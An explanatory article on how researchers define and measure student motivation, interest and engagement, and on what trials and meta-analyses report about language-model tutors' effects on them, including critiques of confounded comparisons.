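# Measured effects of language-model tutors on student interest, engagement and motivation

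## What motivation, interest and engagement mean, and how studies measure them

A language-model tutor is a chatbot that a school, university or company offers to students as help with learning. It answers their typed questions about their work using a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Since 2023, researchers have run trials and classroom studies of these tutors. Some of these studies measured motivation or engagement as well as learning, and their findings conflict. In some, students report feeling more engaged, in others they do less of the work, and in others they hardly open the tutor. The findings conflict partly because researchers use "engagement" to mean different things. One study may record how engaged students felt, while another counts the messages they sent.

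The tutors also differ, mainly in whether they give answers. An open chatbot gives a full answer on request. If a student asks it to solve 3x + 5 = 20, it writes out the subtraction and division and gives the answer, x = 5. A guard-railed tutor may run on the same model, but its developer has instructed it to offer hints, ask questions and withhold answers. Given the same request, it might ask what the student could subtract from both sides, leaving the student to do the subtraction.

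### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

The most common definitions of motivation in this field come from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from experiments that Deci published in 1971. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes intrinsic motivation as the motivation to do something for its inherent interest and enjoyment, as in play and exploration. Extrinsic motivation covers every other reason for doing something.

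Self-determination theory divides extrinsic motivation by how willingly a person acts. Under external regulation, a student works for a reward or to escape a punishment. Under introjected regulation, she works to protect her self-esteem or avoid guilt. Under identified regulation, she considers the work valuable, and under integrated regulation, its value also fits her other interests and values. A student who studies algebra because she wants to become an engineer may work hard and willingly without enjoying algebra. Her motivation is autonomous, in the theory's terms, but still extrinsic. Most people have several motives at once.

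The theory also proposes that motivation depends on three psychological needs. Autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions. Competence is a sense that one can succeed and grow. Relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection, which people feel more when others respect and care about them. Intrinsic motivation should strengthen when these needs are met and weaken when they are frustrated.

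A language-model tutor might affect the first two needs, since a student can choose when to ask for help and what to ask, and quick feedback may make her feel more capable. It is less clear whether software can meet a need for belonging. Ryan and Deci describe a 2006 study of human teachers, by Reeve and Jang, that is relevant to the choice between an open chatbot and a guard-railed tutor. Offering hints to students who seemed stuck was associated with students reporting more autonomous motivation, and telling them the answers was associated with less. Because these are correlations and concern human teachers, they only suggest a hypothesis about chatbots. The theory also distinguishes structure (clear goals, consistent rules, informative feedback) from control, which is pressure to behave in a particular way. A student could experience a tutor's refusal to give the answer as either.

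### Situational and individual interest

Motivation can be general, but Renninger, in *Interest and Motivation in Informal Science Learning*, stresses that interest is tied to particular content, such as physics, and that it includes stored knowledge and value as well as good feelings. The present task or tool sparks situational interest, which may pass. Individual interest is a lasting inclination to return to a subject by choice.

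The standard account of how one grows into the other comes from Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, describe the phases in some detail:

- Triggered situational interest: something new, surprising or incongruous catches the student's attention. The feeling need not be pleasant, and confusion can do it.
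- Maintained situational interest: attention holds over repeated encounters, usually with support from a teacher or from the design of the task, and the student begins to see some personal value in the content.
- Emerging individual interest: the student looks for material unprompted, asks her own questions and gives the subject some of her free time. A serious difficulty can still put her off.
- Well-developed individual interest: she persists through difficulty without outside support, and the subject has become part of how she sees herself.

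Renninger, Bachrach and Hidi explain in *Triggering and maintaining interest in early phases of interest development* that the model has "phases" rather than "stages" because interest can stagnate, fall off or disappear without opportunity and support. They also cite Mitchell's 1993 study of a high school classroom, in which group work, puzzles and computers triggered situational interest, and meaningful content could make it last longer. A chatbot could plausibly trigger interest in the same way, partly because it is new. A novelty effect is a rise in interest or use that comes from newness and fades with familiarity.

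The four-phase model is influential but not settled. Rotgans and Schmidt wrote in *Interest Development* that it had only limited empirical support. Hidi and Renninger (2026), who originated the model, have since restated it, again under the title *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*. They call fluctuations in interest normal, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from one high or low rating.

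Renninger describes two composite 17-year-olds at XLAB, a laboratory for school students in Göttingen, Germany. One comes back often to tinker with like-minded people and work out how a CD player uses a laser diode. The other is there because a biology teacher signed up the class. Both may work productively that afternoon, and an observer who saw only that session might not be able to tell which student would return.

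### Three kinds of engagement

Engagement means taking part in learning, which an observer could see. Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004) reviewed the research in *School Engagement* and divided engagement into three kinds. Behavioural engagement is participation, such as attending, doing the work, asking questions and persisting. Emotional engagement is how students react to their work, teachers and school, including interest, boredom and anxiety. Cognitive engagement is the willingness to think hard enough to understand difficult ideas.

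The types of engagement overlap. Effort appears in definitions of both behavioural and cognitive engagement, although a student can finish every exercise without trying to understand any of them. It can also be unclear what a student's emotions are about. Fredricks and colleagues point out that positive feelings might concern the academic content, the teacher or the student's friends. When students use a language-model tutor, those feelings might also concern the tutor.

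Dana is an invented student whose school gives her class an open chatbot in January. Before that, she did 20 algebra problems a week by hand. Now she does 8 and copies the chatbot's solutions to the other 12. She likes the chatbot, whose replies are quick and never sound impatient, and she finds homework more pleasant. She still intends to drop mathematics as soon as the school allows it.

A study of Dana could report a gain, a loss or no effect, depending on what it measured. Her emotional engagement has risen, though mainly with the chatbot. She hands in as many problems as before, so a teacher who counts completed homework sees no change in her behavioural engagement, but she does less than half as much algebra herself. She also thinks about the subject less, so her cognitive engagement has fallen. The chatbot has triggered situational interest, but her individual interest in algebra and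 her intrinsic motivation for it have not changed since December.

### Questionnaires, logs and free-choice tests

The simplest measure is a single statement, such as "I enjoyed working with the tutor." Students mark how much they agree with it, often on a scale from 1 to 5. This is a self-report, meaning that students rate their own feelings or motives.

A multi-item scale averages a student's ratings of several related statements. The best-known scale for intrinsic motivation is the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), which has 45 items in seven subscales. Students rate each item from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true).

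| Subscale | Items | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest/enjoyment | 7 | "This activity was fun to do." | The measure of intrinsic motivation itself |
| Perceived competence | 6 | "I think I am pretty good at this activity." | Should predict higher intrinsic motivation |
| Perceived choice | 7 | "I did this activity because I wanted to." | Should predict higher intrinsic motivation |
| Pressure/tension | 5 | "I felt very tense while doing this activity." | Should predict lower intrinsic motivation |
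| Effort/importance | 5 | "I put a lot of effort into this." | A separate variable, for studies that need it |
| Value/usefulness | 7 | "I think this is an important activity." | Studies of how people come to endorse an activity |
| Relatedness | 8 | "I feel close to this person." | Studies of dealings between people |

Despite the inventory's name, only the interest/enjoyment subscale measures intrinsic motivation. Researchers rarely use all 45 items. They pick the subscales that suit their question, shuffle the items and often reword them to fit the activity. In *Testing the Validity and Reliability of Intrinsic Motivation Inventory Subscales within ASSISTments*, Ostrow and Heffernan tested the subscales on an online learning platform.

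To score a subscale, the researcher subtracts the reply to each negatively worded item ("I thought this was a boring activity") from 8, then averages all the items. Suppose Dana answers the five positively worded interest/enjoyment items with 6, 6, 5, 6 and 4, and the two negatively worded ones with 2 and 3. The last two become 6 and 5, the seven numbers add up to 38, and her score is 38 ÷ 7, or about 5.4. If "this activity" meant doing homework with the chatbot, her score is little evidence of her interest in algebra. EdInstruments' *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory* cautions that scores reflect motivation for the activity in question, not enduring motivation.

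A log measure is a record that software keeps, such as minutes of use, messages sent or tasks submitted. Logs mostly track behavioural engagement. Dana's chatbot log might show 90 minutes and 40 messages a week, and her homework platform's log might show 20 problems submitted. If the two systems shared their records, a researcher could check how many of those 20 solutions Dana had pasted from the chatbot.

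Free-choice tests record whether people return to a task when nothing requires it. Deci introduced the method in his 1971 experiments, which *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes. In the first experiment, 24 people worked on spatial puzzles, assembling blocks to match pictured figures, in three sessions on different days. In the middle of a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever else they liked. A hidden observer timed how many seconds they spent on the puzzles, and this time was the measure of intrinsic motivation. The measure is valid only if the person is alone and apparently unobserved, is free to choose, has other things to do and has no incentive to continue.

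Deci tested how payment affects interest. In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle it solved, and in the third session the payment stopped. The paid group's free time on the puzzles then fell further below its starting level than the unpaid group's did, but the result was only marginally significant because there were so few participants. In a later experiment, Deci replaced money with praise. The praised group kept up its puzzle time, while the control group's declined. Ryan and colleagues note that these samples were also small. Despite doubts about the first results, measuring interest by free time spent on a task became a standard method in the field.

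To adapt this measure to tutors, a teacher could switch the tutor off at the end of a unit and give the class ten minutes with some algebra puzzles, some magazines and no instructions. Researchers can also use logs where the work is truly optional, for instance by counting the ungraded exercises that students open during the holidays.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

None of these instruments can show what caused a score. Students who choose to use a tutor may have been keener from the start. Measuring the same students before and after is not enough either, because intrinsic motivation for schoolwork tends to decline over the school years, according to research from several countries that Ryan and Deci cite. A tutor that slowed the decline would therefore look harmful. Random assignment deals with both problems. If a lottery decides which students get the tutor, the groups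 do not differ systematically beforehand, and researchers can attribute later differences to the tutor, as Kraft (2020) explains.

Suppose 200 students enter such a lottery and 100 receive access. At the end of term, all 200 rate algebra on the interest/enjoyment subscale. The students with access average 4.5 and the others 4.2, so the estimated effect is the difference, 0.3 points.

That figure is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the tutor, and it counts students who never used it. If only 40 of the 100 ever logged in, and these 40 average 5.1 while the other 60 average 4.1, the group's average is still (40 × 5.1 + 60 × 4.1) ÷ 100 = 4.5. The one-point difference between users and non-users is not a reliable estimate of the tutor's effect, because students chose whether to log in, and comparing them on that basis reintroduces the self-selection that the lottery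 removed.

A sounder way to estimate the tutor's effect on those who used it is to assume that the offer alone did nothing for the 60 who stayed away, and that nobody in the other group got access. The whole 0.3 must then come from the 40% who logged in, so the effect on them is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 points. Statisticians call this a complier average causal effect. The *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022) from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for reviewing education research, has a chapter on such estimates.

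In a crossover design, every student tries both conditions in a randomly assigned order. Suppose half the class rates the first unit 4.8 on average with the tutor and the second 4.4 without it. The other half rates the first unit 4.5 without the tutor and the second 4.7 with it. The tutor's advantage is 0.4 in one half and 0.2 in the other, for an average of 0.3. Averaging removes any general drift between the units, here a drop of 0.1 that inflated the tutor's advantage in the half that had it first. The design needs fewer students because each student is compared with herself. But after the swap, every student has had the tutor and there is no untreated group left for comparison, so a crossover is better suited to measuring effects that appear while the tutor is in use than effects that last.

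To compare results from different scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores among students:

Effect size = (average of the tutor group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

If the SD of the algebra ratings is 1.2 points, the effect in the lottery example is 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25 SD. That would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

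Whether 0.25 SD is large depends on the benchmark. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's old convention treats 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but it rests on a handful of laboratory studies from the 1960s. Kraft examined almost 750 randomised trials in education. According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the median effect was 0.10 SD, and Kraft proposed calling effects under 0.05 SD small and those over 0.20 SD large. Kraft (2023) adds in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* that 36% of the effects fall below 0.05 SD. These benchmarks come from standardised achievement tests, so they may not suit ratings of enjoyment. Effects also tend to be larger when researchers measure them soon after a programme ends, or choose an outcome close to what the programme directly changes.

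Statistical significance depends on the number of students as well as the size of the effect. The What Works Clearinghouse calls a finding significant if an effect at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the programme had no impact. For an effect of 0.25 SD with 100 students in each group, that probability is about 8%, so the finding is not significant. With 200 students in each group, the same effect would be significant, with a probability well below 5%.

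### Cultivation

Many hopes for language-model tutors concern cultivation, which means causing a lasting rise in a student's individual interest in a subject or her intrinsic motivation for it. This is a stronger claim than engagement, which can be brief and tied to one situation. A student who spends twenty minutes questioning a chatbot about quadratic equations is engaged for that time, whatever she does afterwards. The tutor has cultivated her interest only if she now cares more about algebra itself, would not have come to do so without the tutor, and will still care when the tutor is no longer new or no longer there. In the four-phase model, she has to move from situational to individual interest.

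A study to show this would need to combine several of the methods above. Six months after the lottery, with the tutor switched off, the school might offer all 200 students an algebra workshop that carries no credit. If 30 of the 100 students who once had access to the tutor sign up, and 18 of the other 100 do, the intention-to-treat effect on a free choice is 12 percentage points. Counting how many students return to the tutor would be a poorer test, because a student can stop using one resource without losing interest in the subject. Renninger's young tinkerer, for example, might stop visiting the laboratory because he found a livelier discussion of CD players online, and still be just as interested in physics.

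## The case that AI tutors raise engagement and motivation

The case for language-model tutors starts from what one teacher cannot do for a full classroom. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, list three long-standing problems with lectures. The teacher sets the pace, so the lesson is too fast for some students and too slow for others. Students rarely get their questions answered when they have them. Their attention also lapses. Any lesson where one teacher has many students shares these problems to some degree. A good private tutor avoids them, but there are far too few for every student to have one.

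A chatbot can provide some of a private tutor's help at any hour. A student who gets stuck on homework can ask it instead of giving up or waiting for the next lesson. It replies within seconds, at the level of her question, and she can ask it to explain a step again without classmates hearing. On this view, getting unstuck makes her feel capable, and self-determination theory counts a sense of competence among the conditions for intrinsic motivation. She then expects to succeed, so she tries the next problem instead of skipping it, and she enjoys the work more because her effort produces results. If this is right, students with an AI tutor should feel more capable, try harder and enjoy the work more than students without one.

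### A physics tutor at Harvard

The best-known evidence comes from Kestin and colleagues' crossover trial with 194 students in a large physics course at Harvard University. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the other covered the same material in class. The groups swapped the following week, when the topic was fluid flow. Students took a short test before and after each lesson, then rated four statements about the experience from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

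The class was a tougher comparison than an ordinary lecture because it used active learning, in which students spend much of the session working on problems and discussing them. Miller, one of the researchers, called the course "very, very well taught" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

The tutor ran on GPT-4, with instructions to keep students actively working, avoid overloading them and encourage the belief that ability grows with effort. With instructions alone, GPT-4 did not reliably go through multi-part problems in order, so the team built a platform that led students through each part in turn, as the instructor did in class. GPT-4 could also make mistakes in physics, so the team put complete step-by-step solutions into the prompts. The lessons included specially recorded videos. Afterwards, 83% of students thought the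 tutor's explanations were at least as good as those of the human instructors.

Students learned more with the tutor. From a starting level of 2.75, the median test score rose to 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class. These gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points are the basis for the 2024 preprint's claim that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. After adjusting for earlier physics scores and other differences, the researchers estimated the tutor's advantage at 0.63 SD. A second method, which allows for students who reached the top of the scale, gave 0.73 to 1.3 SD. The abstract of the journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), replaced "more than twice as much" with "significantly more".

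The tutor lessons also tended to be shorter than the class. Students spent a median of 49 minutes on them, although 30% took more than an hour. The researchers assumed 60 minutes of learning for the class, which is the 75-minute session minus 15 minutes of tests. Students who spent longer on the tutor lessons did not score higher.

The ratings differed less between the tutor and the class than the test scores did. For "I felt engaged", the average was 4.1 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, a difference of about 0.53 SD. For "I felt motivated when working on a difficult question", it was 3.4 with the tutor and 3.1 in class, or about 0.32 SD. The Gazette's headline, "Engagement doubled", is wrong, because it was the learning gain that more than doubled.

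Responses to the other two statements, "I enjoyed the class session today" and "I feel confident that, with enough effort, I could learn difficult physics concepts", did not differ significantly between the tutor and the class. Of the four statements, the one about enjoyment comes closest to measuring intrinsic motivation. The results don't support the idea that the tutor engaged students by making them feel capable, though a single lesson may be too short to change how capable a student feels.

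Some test results are also missing. Each of the 194 students could have taken one test after the tutor and one after the class, but the analysis includes only 142 from the tutor and 174 from the class. If the students missing from the tutor lessons were less interested than the rest, the tutor's ratings are too high. Judging by the figures in the preprint, the significance tests for the ratings also treated each rating as coming from a different student, although most students gave two. Pairing each student's ratings would probably have made the comparison more precise, so the failure to pair them is unlikely to have created the difference.

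A larger difficulty is that the tutor lesson and the class differed in many ways. Students worked alone at home, at their own pace, with videos and a chatbot, while in class they worked among other people at the instructor's pace. A student might have felt more engaged at home because she could skip what she already knew, because she had to keep answering the chatbot but could sit back in class, or just because she liked being at home. The trial cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot rule out a novelty effect, since each student had only one tutor lesson.

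The researchers scheduled the home lessons and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED, an American public broadcaster. The ratings therefore come from students who had an appointment to use the tutor, and they do not show how many would have opened it unprompted.

### Feedback on essays and programs

A language model can also comment on work that a student has already written. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) asked 459 upper secondary students of English as a foreign language to write an argumentative essay and then revise it. They randomly assigned some students to receive comments from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the rest to receive only a general instruction to revise.

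Students who received comments reported more motivation for future writing tasks (0.36 SD) and more positive emotions (0.34 SD). An automated scoring program also scored their revised essays 0.19 SD higher.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, give further details of this trial. Students who had received comments on their first essay said they were more motivated to write, but they did not do significantly better on a second essay on a new topic (0.13 SD). By far the largest effect was on how useful students found the guidance (1.19 SD), which is unsurprising because the other students had to revise without being shown what was wrong. The trial is good evidence that feedback from GPT-3.5 motivates students more than no feedback does, though a teacher's comments might have motivated them just as much.

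Some other trials that Chen and colleagues summarise gave the comparison group more help. Kinder and colleagues (2025) asked 269 trainee teachers in Germany to judge a fictitious teacher's recommendation about a pupil and to justify their view in writing. One group then received comments from GPT-4 on their own answers, while the other received a standard text by experts that gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it. The GPT-4 group found their feedback more useful and interesting than the other group did, and spent more time on each word. On the next case, they wrote longer answers and justified their decisions slightly better, but their decisions were correct no more often.

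This comparison tests the idea of help at the right level more directly than the essay trial does, because both groups received competent feedback but only one received feedback on its own work. It also includes two signs of effort, reading time and length of writing, that do not depend on students' self-ratings. However, longer answers do not always reflect harder thinking, and trainee teachers on a master's course are probably easier to interest in feedback than most 15-year-olds.

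Two trials in programming courses tested AI explanations of compiler errors, the often cryptic messages that appear when a computer cannot process code. Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) gave some of their 248 students GPT-4o explanations in addition to the standard messages. In short questionnaires that appeared at random times while they worked, these students reported more focus after an error, and less confusion and frustration, than the other students did. An advantage of this method is that students do not have to remember how they felt.

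Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined persistence in the records of 257 beginners who worked through 141 programming tasks. On tasks where GPT-4 explained the errors, students were slightly less likely to take a break or to keep making attempts without progress. They also scored slightly higher. Almost all of these differences disappeared on tasks where the researchers had switched the explanations off. The two studies are consistent, at least in the short term. Students felt less frustrated after errors and were slightly less likely to get stuck.

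### Homework in four Italian classes

A tutor that students use for a whole lesson or homework assignment has more opportunity to affect motivation than a comment or an error message. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, tested one for about eight weeks with 76 students at a technical school in Verona. The students were in four classes, two with a median age of 16 and two with a median age of 18. All had the same English teacher and attended the same lessons. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to ordinary homework or homework with GPT-4.

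For each exercise, the teacher supplied the purpose, a description and an example. GPT-4 generated a teaching plan, and the researchers put the exercise and the plan into the tutor's instructions. Students in the tutor group worked through the exercise in conversation, question by question, without seeing the original. The other students typed their answers on the same website. The teacher could not see what anyone wrote, and no student had to complete a minimum amount of work.

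The tutor revealed the answer to 365 of the 1,549 questions covered in the conversations, and students solved 940 right away. These counts were made by GPT-4o and may contain errors. The older students, who wrote about history and literature, typically began with a fairly complete answer and then improved it in response to the tutor's comments.

Each week, students rated their homework on four six-point scales. The tutor group's ratings were 0.59 SD higher both for how interesting the homework was and for whether they had the resources they needed. They also rated the homework as more useful and more comprehensive, but these differences were not significant. Under a strict correction for testing four ratings, which requires a p-value below 0.0125, the result for interest remains significant (p = 0.011) but the result for resources narrowly misses (p = 0.015).

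The effect on interest in homework is large for an educational trial, but eight weeks with the tutor produced no measurable increase in interest in English. Vanzo and colleagues asked students 22 questions before and after the trial about their confidence in English, their homework and their lessons. One item was the statement that the contents of the English programme did not interest them. After correction for the number of questions, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of them. Opinion improved more in the tutor group on every question about homework, so there may have been effects too small for a trial of 76 students to detect.

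The website logged 292 completed conversations from the tutor group and 292 assignments handed in by the other group, so students with the tutor did not do noticeably more homework. They did write more, with a median student contribution of 143 words per conversation, compared with 74 words per ordinary assignment. Part of that difference comes from the format, because a student who corrects an answer in a chat has to type it again. Among the younger students, those who typed more also learned more, although this may be because keen students do more of both.

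Students might enjoy homework more just because it demands less of them, so Vanzo and colleagues also tested what they had learned. Across all four classes, the tutor group gained 0.25 SD more on a multiple-choice test, which was not significant. Among the younger students, the tutor group gained 0.60 SD more, and among the older students it gained nothing extra. The result for the younger students was significant at the 5% level only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a benefit but not for harm. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. There is no sign in the test scores that students learned less from the more interesting homework, but the scores are too imprecise to rule out a small loss.

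At the end of the Verona study, 32 of the 35 students in the tutor group who answered wanted to keep using the tutor, and the three who did not were all in their final year. Students often like such assignments. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) reports that an exercise in which students worked through study questions with a custom chatbot before each class was popular in course surveys. Surveys like these have no comparison group. The Verona study had one, but its students sat in the same rooms as the tutor group. Some of them probably knew that their classmates had a chatbot, which may have made their own homework seem duller.

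### What the pooled reviews found

Most trials of language-model tutors are small, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into SDs and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average is often written as *g*, the effect size described earlier with a small correction for studies with few participants. It is more informative when the studies agree. A common measure of disagreement is *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that chance alone would not explain.

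Heung and Chiu (2025), in *How ChatGPT impacts student engagement from a systematic review and meta-analysis study*, screened 766 articles and found 17 usable studies with 1,735 students. Learning with ChatGPT had a medium positive effect on overall engagement compared with learning without it. By convention, a medium effect is about 0.5 SD. The review covered behavioural, cognitive and emotional engagement.

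A larger review of the same question, *Can Learners' Use of GenAI Enhance Learning Engagement?* (2025), combined 91 effects from 31 studies. The average effect was 0.65 SD, with an *I*² of 90%, which means the results varied widely between studies. The effect was 0.95 SD for cognitive engagement, 0.55 for emotional engagement and 0.48 for behavioural engagement. In universities, the effect on behavioural engagement was smaller (0.38 SD) and not significant. The reviewers suggest that university students may use AI to complete tasks such as papers without taking a more active part in discussions and other activities.

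The high figure for cognitive engagement, 0.95 SD, may partly reflect how well students did rather than how hard they thought. The reviewers labelled this category "cognitive development", and their search terms included "learning achievement" and "learning performance". The published *I*² also implies that the calculation treated all 91 effects as independent, although each study supplied three on average. Results from the same students tend to be similar, so the average is less certain than it appears.

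Deng and colleagues (2025) covered motivation as well as achievement in 62 experiments with ChatGPT. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall effect as 0.70 SD. ChatGPT improved academic performance, motivation, positive feelings and higher-order thinking, and it reduced mental effort. The lower mental effort is ambiguous, because a student can save effort by reading a clear explanation or by copying an answer. Deng and colleagues criticised many of the experiments for unjustified sample sizes, poor checks on whether the groups were alike at the start, and simplistic measures.

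Their review is less encouraging about self-efficacy, a student's belief that she can succeed at a task. Its findings suggest that such tools do not automatically make students feel more capable, according to *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle. Similarly, the Harvard trial found no significant difference in confidence, and the Verona trial found no significant effect on any of its questions about confidence in English. However, *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a study in which sixth-grade students used custom chatbots for mathematics and physics, and the chatbots' explanations improved their self-efficacy, situational interest and positive emotions.

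A central claim in the argument for tutors is that students who feel capable try harder and enjoy the work more. The sixth-grade results fit that claim. In Cambridge and Verona, however, students felt more engaged or more interested without a clear gain in confidence. Something else about the tutor may have appealed to them, such as quick replies, control over pace or novelty.

### Effects by role and length of use

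The largest of these reviews, *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers 133 studies published up to March 2025. It groups outcomes by a theory of the purposes of education. Motivation and interest fall under "subjectification", the development of a student as an independent person, together with enjoyment, self-efficacy and the ability to manage one's own learning. The average effect was 0.65 SD (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.80), which combines all these outcomes and is not an estimate for motivation alone.

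The confidence interval describes the average effect, not the range of effects across studies. *I*² was 86%. If the 54 comparisons were about equally precise, the published figures would imply that true effects vary between studies with an SD of about 0.5. Most would lie between roughly −0.4 and 1.7. On these figures, a school that introduced a chatbot could see anything from a moderate loss of motivation to a very large gain.

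Huang and colleagues sorted the comparisons by the chatbot's role, the length of use and the number of participants to explain the variation. They classed a chatbot as a tutor if it gave tailored guidance and feedback, as a partner if it worked with the student as a peer would, and as a tool if it only supplied information or helped with a task.

| Group of comparisons | Number | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
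|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot as tutor | 24 | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.07 |
| Chatbot as partner | 11 | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |
| Chatbot as tool | 19 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| Less than 1 week | 10 | 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.86 |
| 1 to 4 weeks | 12 | 0.29 | 0.00 to 0.58 |
| 4 to 8 weeks | 15 | 0.67 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| More than 8 weeks | 17 | 0.96 | 0.71 to 1.20 |
| 1 to 50 participants | 14 | 1.04 | 0.75 to 1.34 |
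| 51 to 100 participants | 26 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| More than 100 participants | 14 | 0.47 | 0.22 to 0.72 |

Chatbots acting as tutors had the largest effects, as proponents of tutors would expect. But the comparison between roles was not randomized, and researchers who build a tutor may also plan their lessons more carefully or measure outcomes closer to what the tutor teaches. The difference between roles was also only just significant (p = 0.048).

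The pattern for length of use is also unreliable. Huang and colleagues found the weakest effects in studies of one to four weeks and the strongest in those of more than eight. *Can Learners’ Use of GenAI Enhance Learning Engagement?* found the strongest effects, at 0.86 SD, in studies lasting between a day and a month, and effects of 0.65 SD in those of one to four months. The two reviews cover different outcomes, which may explain some of the conflict. Neither followed the same students over time, so they can't show whether a student's motivation grows or fades.

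Schools are also poorly represented. Of the 133 studies, 81% came from universities and 78% came from Asia. For secondary students, the average effect on motivation and related outcomes was 0.34 SD, but this was based on seven comparisons and the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.73, so the true effect could be zero. These reviews therefore offer little firm evidence about secondary schools, where boredom with compulsory subjects is perhaps most familiar.

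### Missing studies and a retraction

Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. If that has happened here, the small studies in a review will show larger effects than the big ones, because the disappointing small studies are missing. The last three rows of the table show this pattern. Huang and colleagues confirmed it with Egger's test (p = 0.0016), which checks whether a study's precision is linked to its result.

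They nevertheless considered the finding robust. The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing, gave an estimate of zero. They also calculated that it would take 872 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average non-significant. The second figure offers limited reassurance, because an effect can remain significant while being far smaller than 0.65 SD. The average from studies with more than 100 participants, 0.47 SD, is probably a better guide. The larger effects in small studies might be real, since it is easier to support 30 students well than 300, but even then a large school system should expect the smaller figure.

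*Can Learners' Use of GenAI Enhance Learning Engagement?* found no significant sign of missing studies using Egger's test (p = 0.26) or a second test, which came closer to significance (p = 0.08). These tests are hard to interpret when studies differ as much as these do.

A well-known review by Wang and Fan (2025) is no longer usable. Lawson and colleagues note that it was retracted on 22 April 2026, after discrepancies in the analysis reduced the editors' confidence in it. The review had combined 51 studies and estimated that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.87 SD, with moderate benefits for students' perceptions of learning. The National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* treats the case as an example of a wider quality problem in the field.

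Lawson and colleagues had checked each study in that review and found that 31 of the 51 were also in the review by Deng and colleagues. They excluded four of the other 20: a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study that did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and a paper that was itself a meta-analysis. The retraction does not discredit the individual experiments, but the overlap means that several reviews with similar averages rely partly on the same evidence.

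### The objection that the lessons are unlike

Even a perfect average of these studies might not measure the effect of a chatbot itself. Richard Clark argued in 1983 that teaching media do not themselves affect learning. He thought that when a new medium appears to work, the cause is usually a better teaching method or different content that came with it. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that media have distinct capacities, which can affect learning when a teacher combines them with a suitable method.

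Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, apply Clark's objection to the new research. They argue that an effect is interpretable only if the study describes exactly what students did with ChatGPT, describes what the comparison group did, and uses a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the experiments they sampled from the review by Deng and colleagues met all three conditions. They conclude that the averages could be too high or too low, and that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT.

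Lawson and colleagues give an example of a confounded comparison in which one group solves problems with ChatGPT and the other has no help. If the first group does better, the reason could be ChatGPT, or that any help is better than none. They checked whether the groups compared in both reviews' studies had similar teaching methods, equal practice with the kind of test used, and equal time. They were fairly lenient, for instance counting any form of feedback as a match for feedback from ChatGPT. Even so, many comparisons failed, and many others were described in too little detail to judge. Where ChatGPT appeared to improve learning, the comparison often had both a confound and missing information.

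This research concentrates on learning, but the objection applies to motivation too. A student who gets no comments on her essay has reason to feel discouraged, while one who gets comments may feel that someone has noticed her work. Meyer and colleagues may have measured the effect of getting any comments at all more than anything specific to a language model. A further problem, specific to motivation, is that students know whether they have the new tool, which can affect how they rate the lesson.

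Defenders of the trials have two good replies, the first of which is Kozma's. Unlike a teacher, a chatbot can answer thirty students' questions within seconds and let each student move at a different speed. Kestin and colleagues attribute much of their tutor's success to these features and say that a typical class cannot maintain them. Removing them to make the lessons equal would remove what the trial was meant to test. The critics largely accept this, and Lawson and colleagues did not count personalised feedback or direct answers to students' questions as confounds.

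The second reply is that a head teacher considering a tutor needs to know how it compares with what students have now. In the Verona school, teachers usually left homework ungraded or looked at it only superficially, so the realistic alternative was ordinary homework without feedback. Many students who write essays also get little or no feedback, because teachers lack the time. These schools can use evidence on how a chatbot compares with no feedback, even if a human could achieve the same effect.

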